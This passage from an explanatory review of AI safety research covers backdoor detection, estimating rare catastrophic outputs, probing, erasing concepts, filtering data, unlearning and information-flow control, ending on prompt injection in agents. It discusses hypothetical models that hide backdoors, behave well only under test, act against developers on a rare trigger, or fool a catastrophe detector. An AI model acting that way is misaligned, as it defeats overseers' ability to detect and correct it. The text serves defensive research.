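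ARC is more hopeful about defences that examine how a function reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues found one for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Their detector flags any input that requires too many tests. This works because a change that affects very few inputs has to involve a very long branch, and random inputs seldom reach the end of one.

Backdoors are harder to detect in logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each combination of inputs fairly often, so checking individual gates for rare combinations finds nothing. The check would find the backdoor if the formula were written in a certain equivalent form, so its result depends on how the computation is written.

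### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographic results set a more general limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish some backdoored networks from clean ones, even with full access to the weights. Christiano and colleagues prove a similar result for detectors that also receive the input being processed. For general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient detector can do meaningfully better than chance against every backdoor, even when given the trigger.

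A clean result from an efficient detector therefore cannot by itself prove that a network has no backdoor. This limit comes from worst-case results, and ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precisely hidden. ARC finds it much more plausible that training would hide a mechanism in a looser sense, because people can interpret so little of most networks. A defender who can also observe the training process may have enough extra information to find the hidden mechanism.

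## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A detector of unusual mechanisms judges one output at a time. Before releasing a model, a developer may also want a claim about all its future outputs, such as "the probability that this network produces a catastrophic output on this distribution of inputs is below p". Call the network M and the distribution D, and let C be a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The claim is then

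E[C(M(x))] < p,

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from D.

Testing can support this claim only when p is fairly large. Suppose a tester runs the model on n random inputs and sees no catastrophe. If the true probability of catastrophe is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on q. Ten thousand clean trials give a bound of 3 in 10,000, which allows 300 catastrophes a day in a model that handles a million requests a day. A bound of one in a billion requires three billion clean trials, and the detector may be much slower than the model.

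ARC hopes to derive the probability from the weights instead. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure makes them independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸.

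The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single mechanism in the network causes all three, the probability that they occur together could be as high as one in a million, just as one escape plan can defeat several layers of prison security. The estimator therefore needs an explanation of the network's structure that would reveal such a mechanism. ARC expects these explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use them.

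### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any network architecture, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator G receives the weights θ, an explanation π that is not much longer than the weights, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
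- Its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

As stated, π could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an additional input c, chosen at random, and requires G to be accurate on average over c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. In his overview for ARC, Winer gives the working rule that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either in the whole network or in any part of it. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a crude analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs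 and keeps the prediction of 0 for all the others. It may return 1 only given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. The rule matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests would also produce a perfect sample.

A small circuit shows how an explanation can replace samples. Take (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is a random bit. The two inner gates each output 1 a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because both gates use x₂. Sampling would show that 1/16 is wrong, but not why. Given the explanation that the gates share an input, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

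ARC believes that every discrepancy too large to be chance has a reason of this kind. It aims only to match sampling in general, because some behaviour is effectively random and can only be worked out case by case. But ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

### Passing a distribution through a layer

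ARC's most successful estimator so far uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution (the familiar bell curve), for which they are all zero. The method passes these statistics through the network instead of individual inputs. An invented layer with three inputs and two units shows the steps:

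1. Describe the inputs. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply the weights. Let z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ + x₃)/√2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because they share x₂.
3. Apply the nonlinear function. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. This gives outputs r₁ and r₂, each with mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their covariance is a series in the old covariance ρ, which begins ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) and comes to about 0.145.
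4. Repeat for the next layer. Suppose its only unit applies ReLU to r₁ − r₂. This difference has mean 0 and variance 2 × (0.341 − 0.145) ≈ 0.39. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.399 × √0.39 ≈ 0.249.

The exact answer is 0.199. Ignoring the covariance gives 0.329, so tracking it removes more than half of the error. The remaining error arises because r₁ − r₂ is not Gaussian, and higher-order cumulants measure how it differs from a Gaussian. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many weakly related quantities, so its distribution is much closer to Gaussian and a few orders of cumulants may be enough. Each extra order adds a lot of computation, however, because a layer with n units has about n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones.

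### Beating sampling on untrained networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that a refined version of this method beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. For a fixed number of layers of width n, the times needed for a mean squared error of order ε² are

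sampling: n²/ε²; cumulant propagation: n/ε²,

up to constant factors. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, polynomial activation functions, and an error target ε² no larger than about 1/n². The error is also an average over random choices of the weights, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any one network.

The researchers then tested ReLU networks of width 256. Their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

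The algorithm's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks to test whether a value exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. When the true probability is below 1 in 5,695, sampling with that much computation does worse than always answering 0. The algorithm's error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000.

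All these networks were untrained, and their inputs were random noise. Training selects weights for their effects, and some high-order cumulants that the algorithm would ignore can become important as a result. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a way to update the estimator's explanation after each training step. Even the base case is incomplete, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators for random networks.

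Results on trained networks are much weaker. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how likely small trained transformers were to produce rare outputs. Extrapolating from the distribution of activations, the approach closest to ARC's ideas, did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that search.

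ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC used a handful of operations on the weights of a 10-parameter network to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. It roughly matched sampling on a 32-parameter network. It has only partly explained a 432-parameter network, and would consider matching sampling there "a major research breakthrough".

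### Guarantees and what they cost

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, and one alternative is to prove a bound. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, and the researchers used this fact to shorten the proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

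| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Error rate it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |

Checking every input gives the exact answer, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the work, but its upper bound on the error rate is nearly 60 times the true rate. A developer could not use this proof to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

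The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they use the worst case for everything they leave out. Gross and colleagues found that assuming small approximation errors in several matrices combined in the worst possible way gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude too large. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically, in principle, from features that a learned tool extracts from several layers at once. The resulting bounds for whole models are still too weak to exclude anything.

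ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proofs are unworkable for large networks because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Someone making a mechanistic estimate instead assumes that there is no further structure until it is pointed out, as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. ARC's estimate for a network from the same experiment was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But "the estimated probability is below p" is a weaker claim than "the probability is below p", because structure nobody has found could make the estimate far too low.

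### Watching the network train

ARC hopes to turn its estimators into a method for training safe models. The plan has five steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Record that structure as advice for the estimator.
3. Use the advice to improve the mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour.
4. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
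5. Train the model to reduce the estimate.

The last step, training against these estimates, could work even if no one ever observes a catastrophe, because it could respond to events that the weights make possible but that never occur in the samples. Ordinary training adjusts a model only in response to events in the samples. Wu and colleagues showed on a very small scale that the method can work when they used it to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

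ARC wants to watch training because finished weights could contain a mechanism that no efficient analysis can find, as with cryptographic backdoors. Someone who had followed each update might have seen the mechanism form. Training can also select weights that are unusual only by luck. If a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output, the explanation for that average is in the record of the search, not in the network's structure. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take about as much computation as training the model, which would roughly double the total computation.

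Even an accurate estimate might not be enough. If a model will act against its developers only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, almost any distribution of inputs gives that event an astronomically low probability. Matolcsi expects a signal this weak to be lost in the noise of training. ARC acknowledges that its distributions would have to include inputs that no one can yet produce.

The plan also needs a formal definition of catastrophe. An estimator can only work with a mathematically defined function, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Winer considers defining catastrophe the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. A detector built from language models would count as a formal definition, since it is a program. But the estimate would then be the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool the detector. ARC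 hopes mechanistic anomaly detection could catch such cases.

### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

Matolcsi worries most about what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama". The weights contain this association, but the reason for it lies in American history, so an explanation of the network has to treat it as a brute fact about the data. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" might be one too, and an explanation that treated it that way would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which regularities to allow as brute facts.

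Trying to explain everything would not work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might exhaust its resources rediscovering gravity, which the model never used, before reaching the mechanisms that matter for safety.

In 2025, a member of ARC conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem. Christiano gave a more confident reply after returning in 2026. He said that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing against a known opponent, and to accept unexplained facts only about outside data. It would prefer the simplest of these facts. "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. If ARC prefers simple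 facts, its explanation should therefore derive the good behaviour from the model's internal workings.

This answer is better than a hand-drawn line, but nobody has tested it on a network trained on real data. Winer adds that learning about the outside world from samples is safe because nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so.

Correlations in real data can still make the estimate wrong. Matolcsi imagines a model that becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and supposes that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and examining the network may not reveal how often the properties occur together. ARC holds that the estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned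 about such correlations. Such an estimate might be enough to detect a model that has learned that a certain signal will occur and becomes dangerous when it does, but it would not give a reliable failure rate for a model that malfunctions by accident.

### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He notes that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered, but still puts the odds of the second bet at "less than 50-50".

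Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. The earliest evidence of failure may come from the step that turns structure into advice. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

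## Limits on what information a model holds

An estimate of how often a network fails has to account for everything in the network that could cause a failure. A developer can instead make the narrower claim that the network lacks some information that a particular harm requires. A model that knows nothing about modifying viruses cannot explain how to do it, and a model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot save its good behaviour for tests. Such claims often take the form "this model does not represent X", where X is a variable such as the right answer to a question or whether the current input is a test. That sentence can mean at least three things:

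- X is absent. Nobody could compute X from the activations, even with unlimited computing power.
- X is unreadable. No probe of a given class, such as linear probes, can read X from the activations.
- X is unused. The network does not use X in producing its output.

If a variable is absent from a network, no probe can read it there and the network can't use it. But a linear probe may be unable to read a variable that the network uses, and may read one that the network never uses.

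### What a reader can extract

Mutual information, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used to look for plans, gives absence an exact meaning. For a variable X and activations A, it can also be written as

I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees A. X is absent when I(A; X) is zero.

Few interesting variables are absent in this sense. If different inputs always produce different activations, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the activations contain every variable that the input determines, including the answers to questions the model can't answer. Suppose the inputs are questions about capital cities and X is the correct answer. A reader who knows the capitals could work out from the activations which question the model received and supply the answer, even if the country never appeared in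 the model's training data. The mutual information between X and the activations is therefore as high as it would be for a model that knows every capital, so we can't use it to state that a model lacks this knowledge.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this problem by limiting the reader. They start with a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors the reader may use. Each predictor f receives either the activations or nothing (written ∅) and returns a probability for each value of X. The reader must always be free to ignore the activations. The usable information is then

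I_V(A → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | A),

where

H_V(X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](X)],
H_V(X | A) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[A](X)].

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, intercepted messages in code have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from them. Decoding the messages creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information. A network's layers can also create usable information, so a variable that is unreadable in one layer may be readable in the next.

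Usable information is also easier to measure. If the class of readers V is not too complex, the error of an estimate from n samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, unreadability can only be claimed relative to a specified class of readers, and showing that weak readers cannot extract the information is little evidence that strong ones cannot.

### Linear probes and exclusive or

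For linear probes, nobody has to train a probe to find out whether a variable is readable. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that, for a variable X with finitely many values that all have some chance of occurring, these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe of A predicts X with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the probe's output.
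- The average of A is the same for every value of X.
- Every activation in A has zero covariance with X. (If X has several values, this means zero covariance with a 0-or-1 indicator for each value.)

The logarithmic loss in the definition of usable information is convex. With a convex loss, a linear probe does at least as well on average if we move every data point to the average of its class. If all the classes have the same average, the probe then receives the same input for every data point, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

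Exclusive or is the simplest example of a variable that is present in the activations but that linear probes cannot read. Let the activations be two independent random bits, b₁ and b₂, and let X be their exclusive or.

| b₁ | b₂ | X | b₁ × b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When X is 0, the activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1), with an average of (½, ½). When X is 1, they are (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the average is again (½, ½). The covariance is

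Cov(b₁, X) = E[b₁X] − E[b₁]E[X] = ¼ − ½ × ½ = 0,

and the same holds for b₂. The best linear probe therefore gives X a probability of one half every time, and the usable information is 0 bits. A probe that may also multiply the two bits can compute

X = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂,

which is always right, so for this probe the usable information is 1 bit.

Even against linear probes, the theorem limits only expected loss, not accuracy after rounding. A probe that adds the bits and answers "1" whenever the sum exceeds ½ is right in three of the four cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC, since some linear scores can still help rank cases when the averages are equal. It also distinguishes hiding a variable across a whole dataset from hiding it within each class of a task. In the example, a linear probe learns nothing from all four cases together, but X equals b₁ among the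 cases where b₂ is 0.

Nor does the guarantee stop the network from using X. Two ReLU units in the next layer can compute

ReLU(b₁ − b₂) + ReLU(b₂ − b₁) = X,

after which any linear probe can read it.

### Erasing a concept to see whether the network uses it

The theorem also leads to a way of removing a variable from activations. The LEACE method replaces each list of activations a with

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − E[A]).

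Here W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that covary with X, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the activations least, in mean square, of all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that prevent linear probes from recovering X. In one test on a language model's encodings of short biographies, it reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

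Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by erasing it and measuring how much worse the output gets. Belrose and colleagues erased linearly readable information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of several language models, and measured the models' error at predicting text in bits per byte.

| Condition | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.62 | 0.62 |
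| Random directions erased | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| Parts of speech erased with an older method | 4.69 | 3.16 |
| Predictor that knows only how common each token is | 2.66 | 2.90 |

The models clearly rely on part-of-speech information, since erasing random directions had almost no effect. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because after the erasure Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a predictor that ignores context, which suggests that the edit damaged more than its handling of grammar. The older, less precise method makes the models look even more dependent on parts of speech.

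If linearly erasing a variable has no effect, the network might still use the variable by reading it non-linearly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear predictor from recovering a variable without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the variable in encrypted form. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a network trained under constant erasure would learn to encode the variable in a way that linear methods miss.

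### When a correlation counts as a representation

Philosophers generally ask more of a representation than that someone could read X from it. The number of umbrellas on a street carries information about rain, but that alone does not make it a representation of rain. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted criteria into tests for language models:

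- Information: the activations carry information about X, which a successful probe can show.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get X wrong.

To test whether a model uses information about X, an investigator alters the activations so that probe predictions of X become less certain while probe predictions of other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the way that losing X would cause. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time, the edit would have interfered with something else.

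Misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If shifting the activations towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the suspicion. Geiger and colleagues apply the same criteria to the variable B₂ in their small network, which records whether the last two inputs match. They find it natural to say that the network can misrepresent two inputs as the same, and that this may help explain a wrong output.

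The criterion of misrepresentation is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need it, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for identifying beliefs. The criterion of use is less disputed. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it, because it would then not contribute to behaviour.

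Harding's test for use still depends on the choice of probes. Later layers do not output a value for X, so probes have to stand in for the ways those layers might decode it, and the edit has to work against every plausible probe. Harding suggests that these probes should usually be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires, but considers it an open question which probes qualify.

Under these criteria, "this model does not represent X" can easily be true, because failing any one of them may be enough. The criteria are also relative to a task, which *Representation in large language models* criticises as a loss of generality. A model that holds a dangerous fact but does not use it when translating recipes does not represent the fact for that task, but someone else could set the model a different task. If the worry is that an attacker will extract the fact, a safety argument therefore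 needs the stronger claim that no one as capable as the attacker could read the fact from the model.

Harding also allows that if investigators cannot change two properties separately, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Even then, the claim "No linear probe predicts X better than a constant guess" is either true or false once someone has chosen the labels for X and the distribution of inputs.

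### Keeping information out of the training data

The most direct way to keep certain knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

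Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options together. In the latter test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

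The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the effect of a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training.

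O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much for anyone able to train a model, and that a stronger attack might succeed. Filtering appears to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. They suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of the documents.

Removing whole documents from the training data misses information scattered through harmless ones. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but still picked up some French from stray quotations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed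 whole documents instead, the ratio was about 1/30. The gap grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

A model with a ratio of 1/7,000 has still learned something about medical text, so the ratio supports a claim about how little medical information the model holds, not that it holds none. The evidence also comes mostly from how the models were made and how they answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a network.

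### Whether unlearning removes information or hides it

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a finished one. Methods for this are called unlearning. They usually aim for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data, but a model that still holds the knowledge and has only been trained not to output it can pass the same tests.

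One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) with models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, and found that much apparent forgetting was reversible. In one case, unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to 71.0%, and brief further training restored it to about 77%. They sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it ruins the model's other abilities. The goal is irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact, and they found only one case that seemed to qualify.

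A model that recovers missing knowledge when trained again on the missing text may have held that knowledge all along, or it may be learning it afresh. Recovery suggests hidden knowledge if it happens much faster than in a model that never had it, or if the extra training uses unrelated text.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this ambiguity with a test that needs no retraining of the unlearned model. They use the original model, which knows certain fictitious facts, a second model trained without those facts, and the unlearned model. The test goes as follows:

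1. Run the original model on a question with its answer and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its activations with those of the model that never saw the facts. Call the drop in log-probability d₁.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and call the drop d₂.
4. Repeat for every layer.

If the unlearned model's activations still contain the fact in a form that the original model's later layers can read, d₂ will be small. If they contain no more than those of the model that never saw it, d₂ will be about as large as d₁. The score for each fact is

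score = Σ d₁ × clip(d₂/d₁) / Σ d₁,

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 and the sums run over the layers where d₁ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is gone.

The researchers applied the test to 150 models with about a billion parameters each, which they had produced with eight unlearning methods. One model, trained to reply "I don't know", averaged 0.076. It scored 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and descriptions, so nearly all of that knowledge was still there. A score of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not. With the settings that standard measures favoured for each method, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77. One of those two still did badly on tests that use a model's outputs to infer whether it trained on the facts.

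The erasure score also depends on the method used to read the information. For one fact, a common technique that reads every layer with the model's fixed output stage gave a score of 0.801, while the new test gave 0.209. Unlearning had apparently moved the information to where the output stage couldn't decode it, but the original model's later layers could still recover it. A high score on the new test has the same limitation, since it shows only that those layers can't recover the fact. The results also come from small models and short facts, so they may not carry over to complicated skills.

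### Looking up or inferring what is missing

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could also find them, so the model may add little. But this is less reassuring when the model is much better than the person at finding and combining sources.

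A model may also infer a fact that is missing from its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in which language models learned a concept from training examples that each only partly identified it, then applied the concept to different tasks. For example, a training set might give a laboratory's distance from three cities but never its location.

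A filter that judges documents one at a time can miss dangerous information that follows only from a combination of them. Suppose one document contains the random bit b₁, another contains an independent random bit b₂, and the dangerous fact X is their exclusive or. Neither document alone has any mutual information with X, so the filter has no basis for removing either, but together they determine X. A model could also learn b₁ in training and find b₂ on a web page. A filter can catch such combinations only if someone anticipates them, and a model that reasons better can combine more pieces of information.

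The limit on knowledge has to cover everything the model can reach while it works, including documents, tools and its own earlier notes. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this for companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company could leave sensitive facts out of the model, store them in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts.

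## Noninterference and the control of information flow around a model

A company that connects a model to a database of sensitive facts needs to know that those facts can't reach the wrong people. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced an exact way to state this, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). A program satisfies noninterference if changing a protected input doesn't change a specified output. Engineers can prove this about the software around a language model without examining the model's activations.

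### Comparing two runs

Take a program with a secret input h and a public input l, and write P(h, l) for its public output. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all values of the inputs,

l₁ = l₂ implies P(h₁, l₁) = P(h₂, l₂).

Two runs with the same public input must therefore produce the same public output, whatever the secrets are. Goguen and Meseguer considered a system with many users. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates their test, which is to delete every command from the users who must not affect a certain person, then run the system again. The system is secure if that person always sees the same outputs as before.

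Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why a single run is not enough to establish noninterference. Suppose a program receives a secret number from 0 to 16,383 and prints 1. It may print 1 for every number, which reveals nothing about the secret, or only for numbers from 8,192 up. Either way, it prints 1 for 12,000. If it prints 0 for 3,000, the two runs together refute noninterference, but if it prints 1 again, some other secret might still change the output.

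One way to prove noninterference is to join two copies of the program, give them the same public input but different secrets, and show that their public outputs always match. This turns a claim about pairs of runs into a claim about single runs of the combined program, which ordinary verification methods can handle.

### Leaks, permissions and chance

The midpoint program violates noninterference but reveals little. If every number is equally likely, it leaks 1 bit, reducing an observer's uncertainty from 14 bits to 13. A program that prints whether the number equals a single guess leaks less than a thousandth of a bit on average. But small leaks can add up. Someone allowed to run the midpoint program 14 times, with a new threshold each time, can find the secret by halving the remaining range on each run.

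Many useful programs have to leak some information. A login screen, for example, must show whether a password was correct. Security policies therefore allow information to be released by specified routes. In one of Rushby's examples, a message may reach a network only through an encryption device, but its header bypasses the device because it has to stay readable. The policy fixes only the routes, so someone still has to specify what the device and the bypass must do.

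The same definition can protect a system from bad data. If we replace "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", the definition requires that changing an untrusted input never changes a trusted output. This property is called integrity. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy rule to Bell–LaPadula and the integrity rule to Biba, two classic security models. Allowing a secret to become public is called declassification, and allowing untrusted data to count as trusted is called endorsement.

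Most practical tools enforce a weaker, termination-insensitive version of noninterference, which ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. This version can leak more than one bit per run, although people often say that one bit is the limit. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, then hangs when it reaches the secret, so that the last number printed is the secret. They also prove that an attacker can do little better than this kind of counting, which finds a 14-bit number within 16,384 steps but could take 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 128-bit key.

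Language models add chance, since the same prompt can produce different responses. The definition then has to compare probabilities. For programs that always finish, each public output must be equally likely under every secret. For programs that may hang, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, require the two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, to be compatible:

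there is an ω with μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every output q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Suppose a program answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 under one secret, gives each answer with probability 0.4 under another, and hangs the rest of the time. The larger probabilities for each answer, 0.5 and 0.4, add up to 0.9. This is less than 1, so hanging alone could account for the difference. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1 under one secret and the reverse under the other, the larger ones would add up to 1.4, and the program would fail the test.

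### Following data through an agent

An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary code. The model outputs tool calls, such as reading an inbox or making a payment, and the code runs them and returns the results. Those results may contain instructions an attacker planted for the model, which is called prompt injection. Filters for suspicious text catch some attacks but guarantee nothing. Information-flow control instead tracks where data came from.

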